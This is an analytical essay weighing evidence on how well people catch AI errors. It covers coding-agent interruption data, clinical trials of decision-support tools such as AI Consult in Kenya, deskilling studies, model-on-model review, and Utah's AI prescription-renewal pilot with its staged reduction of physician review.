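The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. After hundreds of sessions without a disaster, users may stop reading the agent's work and mostly interrupt it for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups.

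Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30 (both numbers are invented). If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 330. The new user can also stop an action without interrupting, by refusing permission. Total intervention could therefore fall while the rate of interruptions per turn rises. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise itself as small, stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

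The users may not be comparable either. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting makes new users more likely to use manual approval.

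Anthropic is studying its own product here, and it concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That conclusion suits a company that sells agents. Anthropic was open about the other explanations, but outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

Surveys by other researchers only partly support the optimistic reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting the agent run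 with little active monitoring, and one interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Both sets of findings are self-reported, and neither survey counted harmful actions, but evidently some people who stop approving steps don't start watching instead.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers granted high autonomy more often for testing (53%) than for planning (34%), but average differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in their ratings. Differences between developers explained 27.6%. This is some evidence that developers have not all learned the same lesson about which tasks deserve more checking, because a shared lesson should make autonomy depend heavily on the task. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some of it may reflect developers who adjust to each task in their own way.

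Hearing about other people's accidents is a poor substitute for feedback, at least in this survey. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps confident developers both read more about agents and approve more of the agents' actions. Knowing about accidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, and one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that "horror stories" had made them more cautious.

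To tell whether users have learned to watch the agent or have become complacent, researchers need to know when it was about to do something wrong. Independent programmers could mark the agent's mistakes in recordings of the same users' sessions, from their first weeks to their hundredth session. If users have learned to watch, they should stop at least as large a share of the serious mistakes as before, and their interruptions should cluster around those mistakes. If they have become complacent, that share should fall, and more of the mistakes should turn up later as faults in the code. To measure productivity, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* linked Claude Code's usage logs to records from GitHub, where many teams keep their code. Linking usage logs to later repairs in a similar way would help answer this question.

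### Can training replace experience?

A course could tell people about weaknesses in language models that would take them years to discover alone, but there is little evidence that such courses work. The physicians in Qazi's study had all taken a 20-hour course, and planted errors still misled them.

A 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group is now mainly of historical interest. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average. But this gain doesn't show whether they could recognise the tasks that the model did badly, a skill that training would have to teach.

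Two laboratory studies come closer to that question, though neither used professionals or a language model. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue by which of two colours covered more of it. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 samples, but it was wrong every time the sample was 40% dark and 60% light. People took on the AI's bias, even though the error should have been easy to learn to spot, since it never varied and the evidence was on the screen.

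*Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a similar task with 175 university students. One group learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages give the same error rate, so the design can separate the effect of the wording from that of the number. The study reports that a warning about errors made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. This is encouraging because such a warning is easy to give, but people who know how often a tool fails still don't know which of its answers are wrong.

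Gaube and colleagues propose more specific training, in which clinicians would work through test cases selected to show a tool's strengths and weaknesses before they use it on patients. They describe the best form of such training as an open question. The training would solve the feedback problem for a while, because the trainer already knows the right answers. A hospital would have to update the test cases whenever the supplier changed the model, or clinicians would keep looking for the old model's mistakes.

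It is hard to find trials that randomly assign professionals to training on when to check a model's output and when to rely on it, and then count how many real errors they catch. Without such trials, a certificate in AI use shows that its holder attended a course, but not whether the course helps them catch errors.

### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

A reviewer who knows where to look must still be able to recognise the error. If the tool does the work, that ability may fade, or may never develop in a beginner.

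The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy and doesn't involve a language model. During the examination, software marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without the software. Their detection rate was 28.4% before they began using the software routinely and 22.4% afterwards.

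This is a fall of about a fifth, and it is worrying because the doctors still had their training and experience. But the study was observational, so it can't rule out changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods. The loss would also matter less while the software is running. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the software raised detection by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points, more than the 6 points the Polish doctors lost without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) reports that later studies of everyday practice have questioned how much the software helps. Doctors also still have to spot any growths that the software fails to mark.

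Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that learning with the software improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The marks might show a beginner what a small growth looks like, whereas an experienced doctor who already knows might stop searching so hard. That would explain why the two results differ, but the trainee study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily have produced its result.

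In a randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin, who both have ties to Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Anthropic describes the engineers as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding faults in it. Someone reviewing an agent's code would need these skills.

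Engineers with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the engineers without it to encountering errors and solving them on their own.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers used screen recordings to sort the assistant's users into six patterns. In three of these, people asked conceptual questions, requested explanations along with the code, or had the model write code and then worked to understand it. Their average scores were between 65% and 86%. In the other three, people handed over more of the coding or debugging, and average scores were between 24% and 39%. Each group had only a handful of people,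 and the patterns were not randomly assigned, so the engineers who asked good questions might have learned the most anyway.

A trial with law students found the opposite of what its designers expected. Daniel Schwarcz, who also worked on the trial of legal tools described earlier, explains it in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. In autumn 2025, second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota received a small set of legal materials and wrote a summary of the rules. A randomly chosen half used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this task. Then, without AI, all the students answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo applying the rules to a new situation.

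Schwarcz had predicted that the students who had used AI would struggle without it, because they would have engaged less with the materials. Instead, they wrote better memos than the others. They had also produced better summaries, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of those summaries. Schwarcz infers that AI helped the students understand the rules and that they retained this understanding. That explanation is reasonable, but if the students could still consult their summaries, some of the advantage may have come from having better summaries to refer to.

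At the end, everyone had about 20 minutes to revise the memo with AI. Weaker memos improved, but the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted small wording changes that blurred their meaning. They may well have, since it is easy to miss an ambiguity in a sentence whose meaning you already know. But part of the pattern could be chance. A student whose first memo earned an unusually high mark was probably a little lucky with the graders, and would tend to score lower the second time even if the revision changed nothing. We can't tell how large that effect was, because no group revised by hand for comparison.

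### Why the results point in different directions

The instructions probably explain much of the contrast between the law students and the engineers. The law students had to read the sources, check the model's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. The engineers had to finish as fast as they could, with an assistant that could do the whole job, and many used it to avoid having to understand the work. Those who asked for explanations used AI more as the law students did, to understand, and scored much better than colleagues who delegated.

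*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an older study of beginners, fits this account. Learners with a code generator wrote programs faster and with fewer errors, and later did about as well without it as learners who had never had it. But the learners with the generator had kept practising, because they had to modify code by hand after using it to write code.

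*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) applies the same distinction to 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. AI can replace practice or add to it, so two programmers can submit the same work having learned very different amounts. The study identifies a pattern in practice records that it treats as a sign of AI use. This pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. These are correlations, and strong programmers may improve quickly whatever they do. The result is still a reason for employers not to judge a junior employee's skill from work done with AI.

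The studies also measure different things. The law and programming trials tested whether people understood material they had first seen within the previous few hours. The colonoscopy study tested a skill that doctors already had, after they had spent months using it with help from software. AI could help a person understand new material while weakening a skill they already have. Schwarcz says his trial can't show the long-term effects, and he still worries about students who use AI before they have learned to analyse a case themselves.

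Learning from a model also depends on the quality of the model's output. The law students benefited because the AI helped them write better summaries. If it had misread a rule and they had missed the mistake, they might have confidently applied the wrong rule in the next stage, when they worked without AI.

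## Which ways of arranging review catch more errors?

An employer can also try to catch more errors by changing what reviewers see and when. Physicians can commit to a diagnosis before they read the model's, or software can mark recommendations that look doubtful. A model can check the physician's work, and a second model can check the first model's output. Most trials of these arrangements found better decisions on written cases or in clinical notes, but the largest randomised trial with real patients found no clear improvement in their outcomes.

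### Who should answer first?

Physicians who make their own diagnosis before reading the model's should catch more of its errors, because they can compare the two and look again if the diagnoses differ. If they read the model's diagnosis first, they may anchor on it. Answering first could also raise the false-correction rate, because people may defend a wrong first answer against a right recommendation.

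*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians using GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The physicians had an hour to work through the same written cases as in Goh's trial. A group of 27 read the model's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the model the case and their answers and decided whether to change anything. The researchers had instructed the model to compare the two opinions, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

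Physicians scored an average of 85% when they consulted the model first and 82% when they answered on their own first and then consulted it. The second group's answers had scored 75% before they consulted the model. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the 3-point gap between the two orders was not (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points.

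For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, physicians did 8.9 points better when the model answered first (1.1 to 16). This doesn't necessarily count against having physicians answer first, because the model averaged 87% by itself. If a model is usually right, physicians who lean towards its answer will do better on average, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. The average scores don't show how many of the model's mistakes physicians caught in either order.

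When the physicians who answered first reconsidered their answers with the model, their score for diagnosis and next steps (out of 4) rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They gained 102 points and lost 13. Some of the gain may have come from simply taking a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

The physicians' answers also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. Instructions to disregard the physician's answers did not always prevent this. If the model repeats a physician's mistake, its second opinion can't expose that mistake. The software could avoid this by withholding the physician's answers until the model has produced its own.

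In Goh's trial, physicians with ordinary GPT-4 did hardly any better than physicians without it on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their larger gains to the way they adapted the program for collaboration. That may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. The trial had no group that pasted the whole case into an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell how much the comparison of opinions added.

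### The cost of committing first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did.

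However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people less if they didn't enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that adopted such a design might therefore face complaints, and the clinicians most inclined to accept a draft without thinking might benefit least.

In the tool-to-teammate trial, six of the 43 physicians who had to answer before reading the model's opinion did not follow the procedure in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Everyone in the group that read the model's opinion first followed the instructions. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took 723 seconds per case, 92 seconds longer than reading the model's opinion first.

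This would add more work for messages to patients, because a physician who has already written a reply no longer needs a draft. Physicians could instead make only the most important decision, such as whether the message is urgent, before they see the draft. In the patient-message simulation, they would have had to judge the symptoms of the child with signs of ketoacidosis before reading the advice about stomach viruses. This seems worth testing, since it would take only a few seconds per message.

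### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that a model makes mistakes, like an instruction to be stricter, may raise both the catch rate and the false-correction rate. A warning about a particular output can raise the catch rate with fewer false corrections if it appears mostly on wrong outputs.

Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that planted errors misled trained physicians, tested both kinds of warning together in 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, that the physicians could choose whether to read. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the six recommendations. One group was given only the recommendations, while the other was also shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and a confidence rating with a coloured signal for each recommendation.

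The signals came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Qazi and colleagues explain in the trial's registration that each model rated its confidence in the recommendation and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If the usual accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would produce a red signal and an average of 95% would produce an orange one.

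Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and different groups of physicians, and the confidence interval includes much smaller benefits.

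The overall score combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. If the warnings changed nothing when the advice was right, they improved scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But some physicians may have rejected good advice because the signal was orange. Suppose the warnings lowered scores by 1 point when the advice was right and raised them by 16 points when it was wrong. They would then help a great deal if half the advice were wrong, as in the trial. If only 5% were wrong, they would do slightly more harm than good, because 95% of cases would lose a point. A hospital would need separate results for right and wrong advice to predict the effect on its own patients.

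The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that people had altered, so it may have given low confidence ratings to answers it would not have produced itself. When a model makes a genuine mistake, other models may make the same one, so the signal could be green. A physician might then trust the wrong answer more than they would without a signal. The breast-screening readers described earlier seem to have made a similar mistake when the software left a cancer unmarked.

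Explanations might also help physicians judge a particular answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested this in radiology. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher (−1.8 to 11.8) than those who had no advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither format clearly helped. Advice that explained the reasoning behind the diagnosis did help. Unlike a confidence rating, which only suggests that checking is worthwhile, an explanation gives physicians something to check against the image.

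### A model that checks the clinician

When a model checks a clinician, the model reviews the clinician's decisions instead of the clinician reviewing the model's drafts. The clinician has already committed to an answer and can ignore an alert that seems wrong. The catch rate therefore depends on how many of the clinician's errors the model flags and how many of those the clinician corrects.

AI Consult works this way in Penda Health's clinics around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years instead of taking a full medical degree, provide most of the care there. When an officer moves on from one part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means it found a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that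 the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. The team first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In early tests, red alerts also appeared too often for missing details of the patient's history. The team made the threshold more lenient so that officers wouldn't start ignoring the alerts, accepting that the software would flag fewer omissions.

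Penda then randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group each note came from. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

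Errors were still common. We calculate from the published figures that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. This disagreement makes the error rates uncertain, but it shouldn't favour either group.

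A more serious problem is that the raters could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Mistakes in recording the patient's history fell by 32%, more than any other type of error. OpenAI funded the study and its employees helped write it, which is another reason to look for independent results.

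The alerts had little effect at first. During February, diagnostic errors were only 6% less common with AI Consult and treatment errors 4% less common, and neither difference was statistically significant. Initially, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, or would have if the software had displayed it. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

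The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but a green tick did not mean that a decision was right.

| Final colour | Diagnoses rated as errors | Treatments rated as errors | Choices of tests rated as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A clinician who took green as approval would still have had a diagnosis that the raters judged faulty in about one visit in five. The colours gave no useful indication of whether the tests were well chosen.

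The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI Consult group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. An alert arrives while the clinician still has the patient in mind, so it gives some of the quick feedback that physicians seldom get.

### Did better decisions help the patients?

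*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, again with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. A treatment failure meant that the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

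Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because some clinics supplied a much larger share of one group than of the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it. Pipeline supplied 2% of the first group and 13% of the second. If more treatments fail at the clinics that supplied most of the AI Consult patients, the tool will look worse in the totals than it does within each clinic. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

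| Treatment failures | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 22 of 1,100 (2%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 38 of 1,500 (2.5%) | 39 of 1,500 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet total failures are slightly higher with it. The adjusted result is the better estimate because it compares similar groups. In the trial's own analysis by clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI Consult, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

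In the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited, Agweyu and colleagues again found better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both their diagnoses and their treatment plans.

Notes can improve without a clear fall in treatment failures. Suppose every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of failures, in line with the earlier study. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Simulations after the early results suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

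The link between errors and failures is probably weaker than this calculation assumes. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides, and others don't take their medicine. A better decision about blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but a telephone call after 14 days can't detect that benefit. Prescribing fewer unnecessary antibiotics might benefit other people by slowing the spread of resistance, without helping the patient recover faster.

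The officers also didn't always follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so the effect might be larger in clinics that keep coaching their staff. Some of the officers without AI Consult may have learned from it during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. This would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

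A less favourable explanation is that notes improved more than care did. Among patients with a fever, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of those in the AI Consult group and 79% of the others, and antibiotic use was no more likely to be correct in the AI Consult group. There was also no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure. These groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a real improvement, but actions such as prescriptions are stronger evidence about care than ratings of notes.

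### A model that checks another model

A second model can check every draft before a person does, without getting tired. This can catch more errors if the second model flags ones that the first model and the human reviewer would both miss. If it flags too many correct drafts, someone has to deal with the false alarms, and revisions may introduce errors into some of those drafts.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a small study from September 2026, compared three reviewing models on the same 100 competition maths problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first answered every problem and got 48 wrong. A reviewing model then read each solution and accepted or rejected it without seeing the correct answer. If the reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and could revise once. The reviewers were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and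 Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Wrong answers put right | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Correct answers made wrong | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 48 |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

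Self-review detected 85% of the errors but corrected only 19%. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, but made few of them wrong. gpt-oss-20b detected 56% of the errors, corrected 25% and made no correct answers wrong. Llama doubled the amount of computing without changing any final answers.

Review by gpt-oss-20b reduced errors from 48 to 36, a statistically significant improvement. Self-review left 42 errors, but the difference between the two reviewers was not significant (p = 0.24), so the study doesn't prove that a reviewer from another model family leads to more accurate answers. However, gpt-oss-20b clearly rejected fewer correct answers than self-review did.

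The reason is less certain. A model may be a poor judge of its own reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b may also be better at judging mathematics, and the study tested only one capable reviewer from another family. The researcher also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, which would have made the model look less likely to reject anything, right or wrong.

False rejections matter more when errors are rare, as they should be with a good model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the two reviewers reject right and wrong drafts at the same rates as in the study. Self-review would flag about 17 wrong drafts and 340 correct ones, so about one in 21 flagged drafts would contain a real error. gpt-oss-20b would flag about 11 wrong drafts and 19 correct ones, so more than one in three would contain a real error. The figure of 19 is very rough because it depends on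 a single false rejection in the study. But a busy physician would probably read 30 flagged drafts more carefully than 357, and so might correct more errors with gpt-oss-20b even though it detects fewer.

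## When can review of every output be replaced by sampling?

Reviewing every output allows people to correct errors before they do harm, while checking a sample mostly shows how common errors are. Nearly all the remaining errors will take effect under sampling, so it can reasonably replace full review only if those errors are rare or mild enough to accept. An employer has to establish this while people still check every output. Utah is running a pilot meant to do so for repeat prescriptions.

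### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

The company Doctronic has an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

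A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs and may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

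The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the plan for reducing human review. Although it is titled a draft, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
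| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after it has taken effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe these steps differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total, but the office later changed it to 250 in each group of drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

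Counting prescriptions by drug group is better than counting them all together. Suppose that 2% of requests were for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The first 250 prescriptions would include only about five for anticoagulants, so with a single overall count, the system could move to the second phase with almost no evidence about some of its riskiest drugs.

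### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed those queries and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

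The 97% is high partly because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had queried. Of every 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 910 and queried 90, and the second approved about 60 of those 90. If the second physicians are as strict as the first, they would also query about 90 of the 1,000. Only about 30 of these would be renewals the first physician queried, so the other 60 would be among the 910 the first physician approved. On that assumption, both physicians would approve only about 85% of the renewals.

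The Doctronic agreement uses the rate of agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum. For a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, so neither 91% nor 97% would pass.

The state's newest pilots let AI start certain treatments, such as creams for mild acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription, and the system needs at least 95% agreement before it can move on. That could be a harder test than Legion's 98%, depending on how the state counts cases where the two physicians disagree.

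### Why agreement isn't accuracy

A physician can agree with a wrong recommendation. Careless review also makes the system look better, because reviewers who approved every renewal without reading it would produce 100% agreement. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews in the first results, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. The physicians did not approve everything, since they queried 9% of the renewals. But even a physician with no stake in the company may be inclined to accept a recommendation that is already on the screen.

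The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record can leave out, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital that stopped the drug.

Metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, can be dangerous for people with failing kidneys. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription and the patient doesn't know. The dispensing record shows regular refills and the patient reports no problems, so the system recommends renewal and the physician agrees. Both are wrong, and a second physician with the same information would probably make the same mistake.

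This also limits what we can learn from another of the state's findings. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. That suggests the system's judgement is fairly normal for a physician, but physicians who all lack the same laboratory result will tend to agree with each other even when they are wrong.

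The office replies that ordinary renewals also often rely on incomplete information. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone, and a doctor covering for a colleague may give each request in a queue little review. This is a fair point, because patients need to know whether the system is worse than what they would otherwise get. But nobody seems to have measured the error rate of either. The office also accepts that recent test results matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

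The office also argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, but not require them, to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude many of the people the service would help most.

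A better test of accuracy would use physicians who don't work for Doctronic. They would see the patient's full record but not the system's recommendation, and decide whether to renew the prescription. A panel could then examine every case where the physicians and the system disagreed, and the researchers could follow the patients to see who came to harm.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the state's AI prescribing pilot to be suspended immediately. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It also argued that renewing a prescription requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because the dose may need to change or the patient may have developed side effects.

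The next day, state officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that it was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend it in April, but the board was worried about an AI system renewing prescriptions without a physician, which is what the first phase is meant to lead to. The officials could say only that the system would have to be shown to be safe before the later phases, and much of the evidence they had in mind was the rate of agreement.

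An opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum* had raised related concerns in March. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the article said there was little evidence about the system before launch, and no plan to evaluate it independently or to publish Doctronic's own findings. The last complaint now looks too pessimistic, since the state published the five-month results in May.

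The state has since responded to several of the criticisms. It set up a joint working group with the board, started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data. It also removed flecainide (used for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (used for headaches) from the list. For anticoagulants, the office proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and refer any patient who reports one to a physician. No findings from the independent evaluation appear to have been published yet.

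About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. We can learn little from this about unsupervised use, because a physician had authorised every renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses.

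Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The agreement covers the 12 months to October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would have to approve any extension. The office hasn't reported in its published answers that any group of drugs has moved to the second phase.

### What 250 correct renewals can prove

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of 250 correct renewals is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The check therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but the system could still make as many as 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit.

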